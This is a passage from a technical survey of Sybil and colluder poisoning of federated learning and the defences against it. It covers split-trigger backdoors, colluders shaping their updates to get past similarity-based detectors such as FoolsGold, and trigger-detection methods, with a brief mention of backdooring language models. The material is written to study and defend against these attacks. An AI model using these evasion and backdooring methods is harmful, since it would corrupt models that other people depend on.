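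The fake updates in this attack partly undo one another over time. Xie and colleagues found that more than 35% of the updates' entries changed sign from one round to the next when the server used the trimmed mean on MNIST. In their own attack, the attacker chooses at random whether to raise or lower each parameter and keeps to that choice in every round. The attacker also adjusts the size of the fake updates according to whether the global model has been moving in the chosen direction. They report that this attack broke eight defences across five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. They also designed a detector for clients that never change direction, but could evade it by reversing a small random portion of the directions in each round.

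Both attacks make the model useless, and neither plants a backdoor. Cao and Gong suggest replacing w′ with a backdoored model but leave this to future work. Such a target might be easier to reach, because Hardt and colleagues' analysis implies that honest data only weakly counteract a model that behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites a study in which sybils inserted triggers into training data.

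### Virtual data

In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls some genuine clients and wants the finished model to classify images of one class as another, such as 1s as 7s. The attack also uses fake clients, which receive invented data so that they can train normally.

The attacker first trains a target model that makes this mistake, using the genuine clients' images with the labels changed. It then takes images of real 7s and alters their pixels, leaving the labels correct, until training on them would move the global model towards the target model. To do this it minimises

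1 − cos(w_r − w_target, g),

where w_r is the global model in round r, g is the gradient of the loss on the altered images, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Each Sybil trains on these altered images and sends the resulting update.

The experiments had 50 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each malicious client added five Sybils. The attacks ran during the last 50 rounds of training. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to 92.4% of the target images on MNIST, 80.4% on clothing images and 63.7% on CIFAR-10. The attack needed no trigger because it changed how the model classified ordinary images.

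These results provide little evidence of how the attack would perform against a defence, because the server only averaged the updates. The attacker also controlled 120 of the 150 clients once the Sybils had joined. Without the Sybils, it would have controlled 20 of 50, a minority that the median is at least designed to handle.

### Sybils and privacy noise

Sybils can also hide harmful changes in the noise that some systems add to protect privacy. Under differential privacy, random noise limits what anyone can learn about a single user from the result. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise.

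*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of differentially private federated learning in which each client adds the noise to its own update. Because noisy updates are normal in this setting, a harmful one looks less suspicious. Honest clients used ε = 8 and Sybils used ε = 0.3, which makes the Sybils' noise about 27 times as large if everything else is equal.

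The attack depended on the server's aggregation rule. Against plain averaging, the Sybils could all add noise in the same direction so it did not cancel out. Against Krum, which selects a single update, they sent identical updates, so there was no distance between them. Against the trimmed mean, they pushed each parameter away from the direction it was moving. The table gives error rates on MNIST with 20 Sybils among 100 clients.

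| Rule | No attack | Simple random noise | Sybil attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3% | 24% | 90% |
| Krum | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 3% | 5% | 85% |

The Sybils in this experiment were existing clients that the attacker had taken over, not new accounts, and the aim was again to ruin the model. Jiang and colleagues brought the error back to 3% with a defence that detects slow training progress and then searches for the clients responsible. The server splits the updates in half, has randomly selected clients report which half produces the larger loss, and repeats the search within that half. But Sybils among the selected clients could report false losses.

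Differential privacy limits how much each identity can affect the result, so its protection against poisoning weakens as an attacker adds identities. With parameter ε, one identity can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, while k identities can change it by up to e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 1.1 for one identity and 7.4 for twenty. If clients add the noise themselves, the attacker can also leave it out.

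### How Sybils differ from real colluders

An identity check may stop one person with three accounts, even if three colluding fleet owners would pass it. Tertulino and colleagues tested such a check by admitting only hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer. The check kept out every Sybil but did not stop hospitals with valid credentials from reversing their own labels.

Real colluders also have their own data. Each road-sign fleet has photographs of different streets in different weather, so the fleets' updates differ even when they all add the agreed sticker. A person with one collection of photographs has to copy it, divide it among the accounts or invent more. Copying makes the accounts look alike, and dividing leaves each with little data.

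Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that real data are valuable to an attacker. Increasing the share of malicious clients with real data improved the attack more directly than giving each of those clients more Sybils. They attribute this to the additional data available for training the target model.

Sybils are easier to obtain in large numbers, though. An identity check may force an attacker to recruit real people instead, which limits the size of the attack and gives a defence against malicious minorities a better chance of working. In the hospital experiments, the credential check followed by the median withstood both the Sybils and the hospitals that changed their own labels.

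### Identity controls and their costs

Certification is the oldest defense against Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* examined 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it.

Certification suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. In the system Tertulino and colleagues built, an issuer checks a hospital's documents and signs a credential with an expiry date. A shared ledger accepts records of model updates only from hospitals with valid credentials. Performance remained the same as without an attack when up to 60% of participants were Sybils. This is almost certain if the server ignores every participant without a credential, so the result mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule. It also depends on the issuer being honest and keeping its signing key safe.

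The ledger checks added about 1% to training time on a local machine. Fees on a major public blockchain would have made training impractical, but those on a cheaper network built on top of one were affordable. These figures exclude the cost of checking documents. Small clinics and foreign hospitals might also find it harder to prove their identity than large local hospitals would.

Phone manufacturers can build a secret key into each device. A server that requires proof of this key can refuse emulated phones, so the attacker has to buy real ones. This makes the manufacturer the authority on identity, as Douceur observed of similar schemes. The requirement would exclude honest people with older or modified phones, and a permanent key can let the operator link a person's contributions to each other. Fung and colleagues mention device keys and CAPTCHAs as possible protections but assume that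 the attacker can bypass them, so their experiments do not measure how much either would help.

Checks on email addresses or phone numbers make each account slightly harder to create, but they don't show that its owner has no others. A CAPTCHA shows at most that a person was present when the account opened, and the same person can then open another. Computational puzzles have the same weakness. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested a puzzle that takes five seconds of processor time for each new identity. At that rate, one processor core could create 17,280 identities a day.

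*OpenCLAW-Nexus* had better results with reputation, which gives little weight to accounts that have not yet made useful contributions. This means that honest newcomers' data also count for less at first. An attacker can still behave well until its accounts have earned more weight, and a contributor planting a backdoor can do useful work on ordinary inputs the whole time.

Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. One approach holds meetings in many places at the same time, because nobody can attend two of them. This applies Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests to people. Another approach compares biometric measurements such as iris scans. Meetings exclude people who cannot travel, and biometric systems require contributors to trust somebody with sensitive data. Neither approach stops a person from selling a credential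 or lending it to a colluder.

A cap on each identity's contribution limits the damage from one account, but works only if accounts are hard to obtain. If a backdoor needs T poisoned examples, the cap is c examples and each account costs p, the attacker must spend at least

p × T/c,

with T/c rounded up. For T = 250, a cap of 50 requires five accounts and a cap of 10 requires 25. If accounts are free, the attack costs nothing extra in either case.

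A cap can even raise the poison rate. Suppose the road-sign collector accepts at most 100 photographs from each of ten accounts. The seven honest contributors can supply only 700 in total. An attacker with the other three accounts can submit 300 stickered photographs, which raises the pool's poison rate from 3% to 30%. In federated learning, the server also needs to limit each client's weight. Plain averaging often weights clients by the amount of data they claim to have, so one account that overstates its data could have as much influence as many honest accounts.

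### Cases outside the laboratory

The attacks on federated learning described here were all simulated, but open admission has been used in practice. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a live training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in which contributors sent updates without central registration or approval.

Attackers have also made real attempts to influence models through many accounts or websites. Google has described spammers who reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail to mislead Gmail's filter. This attack targets labels and uses no trigger.

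The best-known case involving websites is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites that publish similar articles under many domain names. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that chatbots rarely did this, and mostly on subjects with few other sources.

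A chatbot that searches the web can find such an article while preparing an answer, so repeating the article's claim does not show that the article changed the model during training. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without the network's articles. Chatbots also gave the false claims in response to ordinary questions, with no sign of a trigger.

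## Finding colluders by the similarity of their updates

A federated server can compare the updates it receives even if it cannot tell who controls each account. An honest client's update reflects that client's own data, while colluders all push the model towards the same result. If this makes colluders' updates more alike than honest ones, the server can reduce the influence of clients whose updates are too similar. It does not need to assume a maximum number of attackers, and each extra Sybil account adds another suspiciously similar update.

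FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed as a defence against Sybils, identifies colluders by the similarity of their updates. It leaves the clients' software unchanged, but the server must see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Each class must also appear in the data of at least one honest client.

### How FoolsGold sets a client's learning rate

In each round T, FoolsGold gives client i a learning rate α_i between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that client's update the server applies.

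1. The server adds up all the updates Δ that the client has sent so far: H_i = Σ Δ_i,t.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of clients, s_ij = H_i·H_j / (|H_i| |H_j|). This is 1 if the two totals point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It finds each client's closest match, v_i = max_j s_ij.
4. To protect honest clients, it multiplies s_ij by v_i/v_j whenever v_j is larger than v_i. Fung and colleagues call this step pardoning.
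5. It sets α_i = 1 − max_j s_ij, then divides every α by the largest one.
6. It replaces α_i with κ(ln(α_i/(1 − α_i)) + 0.5), where κ is a setting that was 1 in the experiments. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

The new model is the old one plus Σ α_i Δ_i,T.

The first step matters because clients train on small random batches, so two Sybils with the same aim can send quite different updates in a single round. Suppose the random part of each update has four times the squared length of the part the Sybils share. The similarity between their updates in one round is then about 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Over T rounds the shared parts add up while the random parts partly cancel, so the similarity between their summed updates is about 1/(1 + 4/T), or 0.96 after 100 rounds. This assumes that the shared part is the same in every round.

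Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, so Sybils cannot look different just by scaling the same update. The last step removes small leftover influences. Without it, 990 Sybils with a learning rate of 0.01 each would together count for about as much as ten honest clients.

In an example with four road-sign fleets, A and B are colluders whose updates have a similarity of 0.95. C is honest but has many photographs of speed-limit signs, so its similarity to each colluder is 0.5. D is honest and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other three.

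| Fleet | Closest match | After protection | 1 minus that | Divided by the largest | Final learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |

The server ignores both colluders and applies both honest updates in full. Without the protection step, C's learning rate would have been 0.72. C resembles the colluders, but they resemble each other much more, and the ratio v_i/v_j accounts for that difference. With κ = 1, the final step sets any value below about 0.38 to zero and any value above about 0.62 to one.

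### Results against Sybils

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of faces, records of network traffic and product reviews. In the basic set-up, each honest client held all the data for one class, so the number of honest clients ranged from 10 to 50, depending on how many classes the dataset had. This is close to ideal for a similarity test, because no two honest clients had data from the same class.

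FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks while keeping accuracy high. It withstood nine Sybils that planted the white-pixel backdoor, and 990 Sybils that relabelled one digit as another in a system with only ten honest clients. It also blocked Sybils that shared a target label but had different inputs, in a test where they relabelled five kinds of network attack as normal traffic. When the researchers removed the step that protects honest clients from this test, the poisoning still failed, but the model made more mistakes on normal traffic, presumably because the server had penalised the honest client that supplied it.

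FoolsGold adds less than 1.5 seconds per round with 50 clients. But it compares every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to about 50 million for 10,000. For large neural networks, it compares only the final layer.

### A lone attacker and honest clients who are alike

FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. In an earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) measured the damage an attacker could do without any defence. One client that relabelled 1s as 7s made the model misclassify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two such clients raised the figure to 96.2%. FoolsGold therefore removes most of the advantage of a second account but does not stop an attacker who uses only one.

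The researchers suggest combining FoolsGold with a defence designed to stop a few attackers. They tested it with Multi-Krum, which discards outlying updates, against five Sybils and one separate attacker who sent a single powerful update. Multi-Krum alone let the Sybils through and FoolsGold alone let the separate attacker through, but together they stopped both.

FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are more alike than the rest. This can include honest clients, whose updates may be alike for ordinary reasons such as geography. Suppose two honest fleets from the same city have a similarity of 0.95, while a third fleet, a lone attacker, resembles neither. By the formulas above, FoolsGold gives both honest fleets a learning rate of 0 and the attacker a learning rate of 1. If all clients were equally similar to one another, dividing by the largest α would restore them all to full influence,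 including colluders.

Fung and colleagues tested overlapping data. They varied the data held by five Sybils and ten honest clients, from a single class each to a random sample of every class, in 25 combinations. The attack never succeeded more than 1% of the time on digits or faces, even when only a tenth of each Sybil's data was poisoned. They attribute the low success rate to the random batches, which kept honest clients' updates different from one another.

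That result supports FoolsGold less than it seems to. The researchers describe their main experiments as running without the accumulated updates of step 1. Accumulating updates averages out the randomness between honest clients as well as between Sybils, so a server that uses the full method gets less help from that randomness. A plot of accumulated updates on the face data still showed the Sybils as a distinct group. However, all honest clients had the same overlap, so the test did not include a few very similar clients among many different ones. In addition, the published results for the 25 combinations are attack rates, which do not show whether any honest client lost influence.

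### Sybils that know about the defence

Fung and colleagues also tried to defeat FoolsGold with Sybils that coordinate in every round. In one attempt, pairs of Sybils added opposite changes to their updates. These made the two updates look different but cancelled out when the server added the updates together, so the poison remained.

This attack succeeded when the server compared every parameter of the digit model, because the Sybils could freely change parameters that affect neither the model's accuracy nor the attack, such as those for the black background of the digits. When the server compared only the most important 10% of parameters or fewer, the attack rate fell to nearly zero. Comparing only 1% made honest clients look like colluders, and accuracy began to fall. Weighting each parameter by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off.

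This countermeasure is easier to apply to a one-layer model than to a deep network, because a parameter's size in a one-layer model shows how much it affects the output. Fung and colleagues left the inner layers of deep networks to future work.

The other attack exploited the accumulated updates. The Sybils calculated how similar their updates were to each other and sent poisoned ones only when the similarity was below a chosen threshold. With two Sybils on the digit task, FoolsGold caught any attack with a threshold above 0.27. A lower threshold kept the attack hidden but meant sending poisoned updates less often. Sybils that send them only a quarter of the time need four accounts to match the influence of one honest client.

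An attacker with enough accounts and a low enough threshold can therefore beat FoolsGold, as the researchers acknowledge. The right number of accounts and the right threshold depend on the number of honest clients and their data, which the attacker does not normally know. The attacker might also replace accounts from time to time, since a new account has no accumulated updates to compare.

### Networks without a central server

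In decentralised learning, no server sees all the updates. Each computer, or node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbours and averages the models it receives. A node that runs FoolsGold can compare only the models its neighbours send, so an attacker can avoid detection by connecting no more than one Sybil to each honest node.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, address this with SybilWall, a modified version of FoolsGold in which nodes also pass on information about more distant nodes. In every round, a node sends each neighbour the running total of its own models, together with the total of one other node it has heard about. The originating node signs its total so that nobody can alter it on the way. The sending node picks the other total at random, with a weight proportional to

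e^(−λd),

where d is the number of steps the information has already travelled. In the experiments λ was 0.8, so each extra step reduced the weight by just over half.

A node uses these distant totals only for comparison and never averages them into its model. If its only Sybil neighbour closely resembles a Sybil several steps away, the node can still detect the match and reduce that neighbour's influence. The node always treats its own model as trustworthy.

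Werthenbach and Pouwelse ran their tests with 99 honest nodes, each with at most eight neighbours. They varied the average number of Sybil connections per honest node from 0.1 to 2 and found that the attacks became less successful as the number rose. With four connections per node, FoolsGold and SybilWall resisted the attacks, but most of the other defences failed, including the median and Multi-Krum.

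SybilWall only slowed backdoors down. Their success rate kept rising throughout 1,450 rounds of training, but more slowly than the model's accuracy, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once accuracy levels off. Relabelling attacks were easier to resist because honest nodes with correctly labelled examples of the attacked classes counteract them, whereas no honest node has examples with the attacker's trigger. SybilWall also could not stop a single attacker. Adding the median improved its resistance to Sybils but reduced accuracy.

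The defence depends on the attacker having too little computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, so that all the Sybils send much the same model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that an attacker with many real machines, such as a click farm, could break this assumption. They also assume that every honest node has at least one honest neighbour.

### One trigger in four pieces

Colluders can share an aim while planting different patterns. In *DBA* ("distributed backdoor attack"), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided one trigger among several clients. Each client put only its own piece on its training images and gave them the shared target label. At test time the attacker used the complete trigger, which had not appeared in any client's training data.

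Suppose four road-sign colluders cut the yellow sticker into quarters. The server receives an update from each colluder that links one quarter to "speed limit". In a one-layer classifier, the update from an image x with label y is proportional to (y − p)xᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities the model currently gives. The similarity between the updates from two images is then

cos(y₁ − p₁, y₂ − p₂) × cos(x₁, x₂).

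The first factor compares how the two updates change the labels. It is close to 1 for these colluders because they all push the model from "stop" to "speed limit". The second factor compares the images. Using the same whole sticker would raise it, but these colluders use separate quarters that don't overlap, so only the rest of the photographs can make their images alike. Splitting the sticker therefore makes their updates less similar, but the shared target label still contributes to their similarity.

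The combined model, however, learns all four pieces of the trigger. Xie and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that the poisoned model still classified correctly when the image carried any one piece. When the image carried all four, the model classified it as a 2, the attacker's target.

Ten clients took part in each round of the experiments. In the continuous version of the attack, the attackers were among them in every round. With FoolsGold as the defence on MNIST, the split trigger had a success rate of 91.55% at round 30, compared with 2.91% for the whole trigger. The split trigger also did better against RFA, a defence that replaces the average with an approximate geometric median. On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the whole-trigger attack failed under RFA for at least 80 rounds, while the split-trigger attack succeeded.

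FoolsGold did detect the split-trigger attackers. Xie and colleagues report that it gave them smaller weights than the whole-trigger attacker because their updates shared a target label. They explain that the attack still worked because the group's combined weight could exceed the single attacker's. The researchers also matched the two attacks by the total number of trigger pixels. If each piece had a quarter of the pixels, the split attack probably used about four times as many poisoned images. The comparison therefore shows that a group with a split trigger can beat FoolsGold, but not how much of its success came from the splitting. A fairer test would give four colluders the whole trigger and the same number of poisoned images as the split-trigger group.

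In a second version of the attack, each attacker sent one greatly enlarged update and then stopped. After 50 more rounds of training on MNIST, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the whole trigger. This version is easier to detect because the updates are so large.

When Xie and colleagues put the pieces of the trigger in the four corners of an image, success rates were low, possibly because the networks they used process images in small neighbouring areas, which makes distant pieces harder to combine. Success rates were also low when the pieces were in the middle of the image, because they covered the object the model needed to recognise.

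### What happens when one piece is missing

Xie and colleagues did not test removing one attacker, but a simple calculation shows what could happen. Suppose the model scores "stop" 5 points higher than "speed limit" on a plain stop sign, and each piece the model has learned reduces this lead by 2. With only these two labels, the probability of "speed limit" is 1/(1 + e^lead).

| Pieces the model has learned | Lead of "stop" with the whole sticker | Probability of "speed limit" |
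|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 95% |
| 3 | −1 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 5% |

If the server removes one colluder before training, the model learns three pieces and still misreads the sign. Removing two colluders stops the attack. The attacker does not need to know which colluders the server removed, because an unlearned piece on the sign does not weaken the attack.

If each piece reduced the lead by only 1.5, all four would still bring it to −1, but three would leave it at 0.5, so removing any one colluder would stop the backdoor. As with repeated copies of one trigger, a backdoor with a split trigger therefore survives a removal only if the group planted more than it needed.

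Real networks do not add up the pieces this neatly, and they may learn two neighbouring pieces as one pattern. Still, the general idea fits the measurements of Xie and colleagues, who found that the whole trigger could have a high success rate even when some of its pieces had low ones alone. An experiment that removed one attacker at a time and retrained the model would show how much of the trigger the attack can lose and still work.

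### Colluders who adjust their updates to look normal

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning with Cerberus* that splitting a trigger by hand can make each attacker's model differ greatly from honest ones. They say this is why the split-trigger attack fails against Krum, which rejects outliers. Colluders have to keep their updates similar to those of honest clients while also avoiding too much similarity to one another.

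Their attack, Cerberus Poisoning, treats this as an optimisation problem. The colluders train their models to do the ordinary task and respond to the trigger. One penalty keeps each poisoned model close to the one that the same client would have trained without poison, and another reduces the similarity between the colluders' models. To apply the second penalty, the colluders have to share their models during training.

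They also adjust the trigger itself, within a limit, so that the model can learn it with less change. Lyu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far poisoning moves a model. By their analysis, a backdoor generally cannot work without changing the model, unless the model already gives the target label to inputs containing the trigger. A defender can therefore detect the change in principle, but looking for outliers will not reveal it if it is smaller than the ordinary differences between honest clients.

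Lyu and colleagues report that the attack got past all 13 defences they tried, in tests on photographs in 100 classes, images of clothing and loan records. It also succeeded consistently more often than three earlier attacks, including the split trigger. Its attackers are existing participants with real data, so they can hide a small common change among the large differences their data produce.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) also examines how colluders can hide when clients have different kinds of data ("non-IID" data). Its attack, CollaPois, gives all the malicious clients the same pre-trained model, which already contains a backdoor, so they share a target model as well as a trigger.

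A defender can respond by lowering the similarity at which the test penalises clients, but this also affects honest clients. Suppose two colluders reduce their similarity to 0.5, two honest fleets from the same city have a similarity of 0.6, and every other pair, including those with a fifth fleet, has a similarity of 0.1. FoolsGold then gives each colluder a learning rate of 0.54 and each of the two similar honest fleets a rate of 0.13. Colluders are therefore safe enough once some honest clients look more alike than they do, even if the colluders still look related.

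### Collusion between rounds in self-supervised learning

*ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the split trigger to federated self-supervised learning, where clients use unlabelled images to train an encoder. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, and somebody else can later train a classifier on those features. The attackers have no labels to change, so they train the encoder to give triggered images the same features as an image of the target class.

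Each malicious client plants one piece of the trigger. Between rounds, the colluders combine their models, giving more weight to those whose internal patterns match the others'. They start the next round of training from this combined model instead of the one the server sent. This keeps honest updates from gradually erasing the backdoor.

The main experiments had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and the server chose ten at random in each round. Across six pairs of datasets, each with one for training the encoder and one for the later task, the attack's success rate was between 85.6% and 96.6%. Five earlier attacks had success rates between 56.3% and 75.1%.

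Splitting the trigger was not enough by itself. The original split-trigger attack had success rates of 56.3% to 65.3%, slightly below those of BadEncoder, which uses one whole trigger, on every pair of datasets. Wang and colleagues write, however, that distributed triggers did better than centralised ones. In a separate test, the paper's table gives success rates of 69.6% for the split trigger alone, 87.2% for combining models alone and 96.3% for both together. The paper's text swaps the first two figures, but the table is more consistent with the weak results of the original split-trigger attack. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from what the colluders do between rounds.

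Wang and colleagues tested their attack against five defences, which earlier researchers had published between 2020 and 2024. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Defence | What it does | What it needs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Adds noise to hide the backdoor | Noise that weakens the backdoor more than the ordinary task | 87.5% to 92.8% |
| FLTrust | Scores updates against a model trained by the server | Trusted data on the server | 89.7% to 93.1% |
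| PatchSearch | Looks for unusual areas in training images | Access to the images, which a federated server normally lacks | 88.3% to 91.1% |
| PoisonCAM | Masks suspicious activity inside the network | Clean data | 85.2% to 90.2% |
| EmInspector | Compares the features that clients' models produce | A visible difference between malicious and honest clients' features | 45.4% to 51.4% |

EmInspector is the newest of the five and the only one designed for this kind of training. It roughly halved the attack's success, which still leaves a usable backdoor. It compares how the clients' models process images, whereas FoolsGold compares the parameters the clients send. Colluders may find it harder to disguise a shared effect on their models than similarities in their updates.

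Wang and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, which might do better than expected against this attack. To protect the backdoor from dilution, all the colluders start from the same combined model, so every update they send contains the same difference between that model and the server's. With little local training, this shared difference could make their updates very similar, which may give them away. The colluders include the server's model in their calculations to avoid drifting too far from it, which would shrink the shared difference but not necessarily remove it.

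## Looking for the shared trigger instead of the contributor

Colluders who share a trigger depend on one repeated pattern, even if they disguise their updates and spread the poisoned data over many accounts. In the road-sign case, a defender who notices the sticker in one photograph can search the whole pool for it and remove all 300 stickered photographs, whoever supplied them. If the collector has kept a record of contributors, the same search leads to all three colluders. Attackers with private triggers run less risk, because finding one trigger does not expose the others.

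### A common shift in the model's features

Defenders seldom know what the trigger looks like, but they can train a model on the suspect data and examine its features, the numbers that an inner layer computes for each image. A trigger the model has learned tends to change these numbers in a similar way on every image that contains it.

Two older methods look for this change among images with the same label. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and flags a group that is unusually small. Neither method requires information about who supplied an image, and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the defences that need no examples known to be clean.

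A short calculation shows how a shared trigger helps such methods. If the trigger shifts an image's features by a vector u, and a share ε of the images with the target label carry the trigger, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)|u|² to the variance in that direction. The table assumes that there are 1,000 clean photographs of speed-limit signs and that unrelated triggers cause shifts of equal size at right angles to one another.

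| Poison labelled "speed limit" | Largest added variance, as a multiple of the squared shift |
|---|---|
| One colluder, 100 photographs | 0.083 |
| Three colluders, one trigger, 300 photographs | 0.178 |
| Three colluders, unrelated triggers, 100 photographs each | 0.077 |

Sharing a trigger more than doubles the signal, while sharing only the label leaves it slightly weaker than a lone attacker's. Activation clustering can still fail when the colluding group is very large. If the class had only 200 honest photographs, the 300 stickered ones would form the larger cluster, and the method would flag the honest ones instead.

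Clean images also vary, and photographs taken at night could easily form a group of their own. Han and colleagues cite a comparison of five statistical criteria on CIFAR-10 in which none separated clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Such methods often discard a lot of clean data to catch the poison.

### Subtracting what clean images can explain

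Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use a small set of trusted images, normally 30 per class, to separate honest variation from the trigger's effect. For each suspect image, their method finds the mixture of clean images with the same label whose features come closest to the image's own. It then subtracts that mixture:

r_i = h_i − Σ α_ij h_j.

Here h_i are the suspect image's features and h_j are those of clean image j. The weights α_ij are nonnegative and add up to 1. The remainder r_i is the part of h_i that clean images do not explain.

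A large remainder is weak evidence by itself, since 30 images cannot cover every honest variation. The method therefore looks for a shift shared by many remainders in a class. If one class has a much stronger shared shift than the others, the method flags the images in that class whose remainders go furthest in the direction of that shift. It uses the clean images to set the cutoff.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of two datasets with more classes. On every dataset, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. For CIFAR-10, an average that high over twelve attacks means the method found at least 94% of the poisoned images in each attack. When the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the model, the average attack success rate fell below 1%.

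The method's threat model has one malicious contributor and one target label. Once the data is merged, colluders who share both a trigger and a label are equivalent to that single contributor. But the method estimates only one shift per class, so it might miss some of the poison if colluders use three different triggers with one label. It also compares each class with the median class, which stops working if attackers target most of the classes.

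The false alarms matter if the defender wants to punish someone. In the road-sign pool, the method would wrongly flag 2% of the 9,700 clean photographs, which is 194 in total, or about 20 for each honest contributor. Each colluder would have about 100 poisoned photographs flagged in addition to the clean ones, so the defender could still identify the colluders from the counts. But the method flags images only in suspect classes, so an honest contributor with many photographs of speed-limit signs would have more than 20 flagged.

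### Starting from a few known examples

A defender who has investigated an attack may already have some poisoned examples. SAGE compares every other training image with a small set that experts have verified as either clean or poisoned. It gives image i the score

Σ e^(τs_ij) g_j / Σ e^(τs_ij),

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j, and g_j is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a verified clean one. The setting τ determines how much the most similar examples dominate. The features come from a network that the researchers trained on a separate dataset, so poison in the suspect pool cannot affect them.

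SAGE targets correctly labelled poison, which is hard to find by eye. Against three triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also tested it against four backdoor attacks, including three versions of the one in *Wicked Oddities*, and report that it was the only defence to suppress these effectively without discarding too much data. The one competitor with a significantly lower attack success rate discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

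The tests had one attacker, but the approach suits colluders who share a trigger. The defender can use a poisoned photograph from one of them to find similar ones from the rest, including contributors whom nobody yet suspects. If each colluder used a different trigger, the defender would probably need a verified example of each trigger.

### Clean references that colluders supplied

Both methods depend on somebody correctly identifying clean images. Han and colleagues cite a study of five defences that use clean reference sets. Performance collapsed when less than 1% of the reference images were poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one defence perform worse than the random baseline.

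A collector who picked 100 reference photographs at random from the road-sign pool, where 3% are poisoned, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the colluders' poisoned photographs. The danger to Yang's method is greatest in the target class. If 300 of the 1,300 photographs labelled "speed limit" have stickers, a random sample of 30 would contain about seven with stickers. The method could then use them to reproduce the sticker's effect and subtract it, leaving little to detect.

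People can remove stickered stop signs from the sample by checking the labels, but correctly labelled poison is harder to spot. In the same study, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poison that altered an image slightly and kept its label. It is safer to collect the reference images independently of the contributors. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, 30 images per class would mean 1,290 photographs, which a carmaker could take itself.

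### Redundancy and the risk of detection

When a defender removes poison by its pattern, the group's redundancy works differently than when the defender removes people. If the defender finds a share q of the group's M poisoned examples, a backdoor that needs T of them survives when

M(1 − q) ≥ T.

With T = 250, the defender has to find the following shares.

| Poisoned examples planted | Share the defender must find |
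|---|---|
| 300 | More than 17% |
| 500 | More than 50% |
| 2,500 | More than 90% |
| 25,000 | More than 99% |

Ten colluders would need 50,000 examples, or 5,000 each, to survive a detector that finds 99.5% of the poison. To survive the removal of one member, they need only 28 each. The 50,000 figure assumes that the detector stays equally accurate and that the examples it misses are as effective as the rest. In practice, more copies usually make the shared shift easier to detect, until the poison becomes so common that it looks normal.

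Colluders can try to keep the redundancy but make the copies less alike. They might use a faint trigger, change it from image to image, or add "cover" images that have the trigger and a correct label, which make poisoned images harder to tell from clean ones. Yang and colleagues included attacks of all these kinds in their tests. The benefit of variation is limited because different triggers strengthen one backdoor only if the model responds to them similarly, and methods that examine features look for that response.

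Detection is harder when the attack needs only a tiny share of the data. Yang and colleagues mostly tested poison rates of 1% or 5%. The 250 documents that were enough to backdoor a large language model made up a far smaller share of its training text, and that would still be true if the attackers doubled them to be safe. The shared shift adds variance almost in proportion to the poison rate, so it would add very little here. Training text for language models also has no class labels to sort it by.

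### Patterns planted by the server

A federated server has no images to search, but it can plant its own pattern in the global model and check how each client's training affects that pattern. The pattern serves as a test, whereas backdoor adversarial training uses the defender's own triggers to weaken backdoors.

BackdoorIndicator, the first method of this kind, uses the way backdoors with the same target label help preserve each other. Before a round, the server trains the model to assign random labels to images unrelated to the task, such as handwritten characters for a model that recognises animals and vehicles. Honest training tends to erase these associations, but planting a backdoor for label 0 tends to preserve those that also lead to label 0. When clients return their updated models, the server tests them on the unrelated images and flags any client whose model still scores above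 95% for some label.

The weakness is that neural networks often classify unfamiliar images confidently. An honest client's model may happen to classify most handwritten characters as "0" and so be mistaken for a poisoned one.

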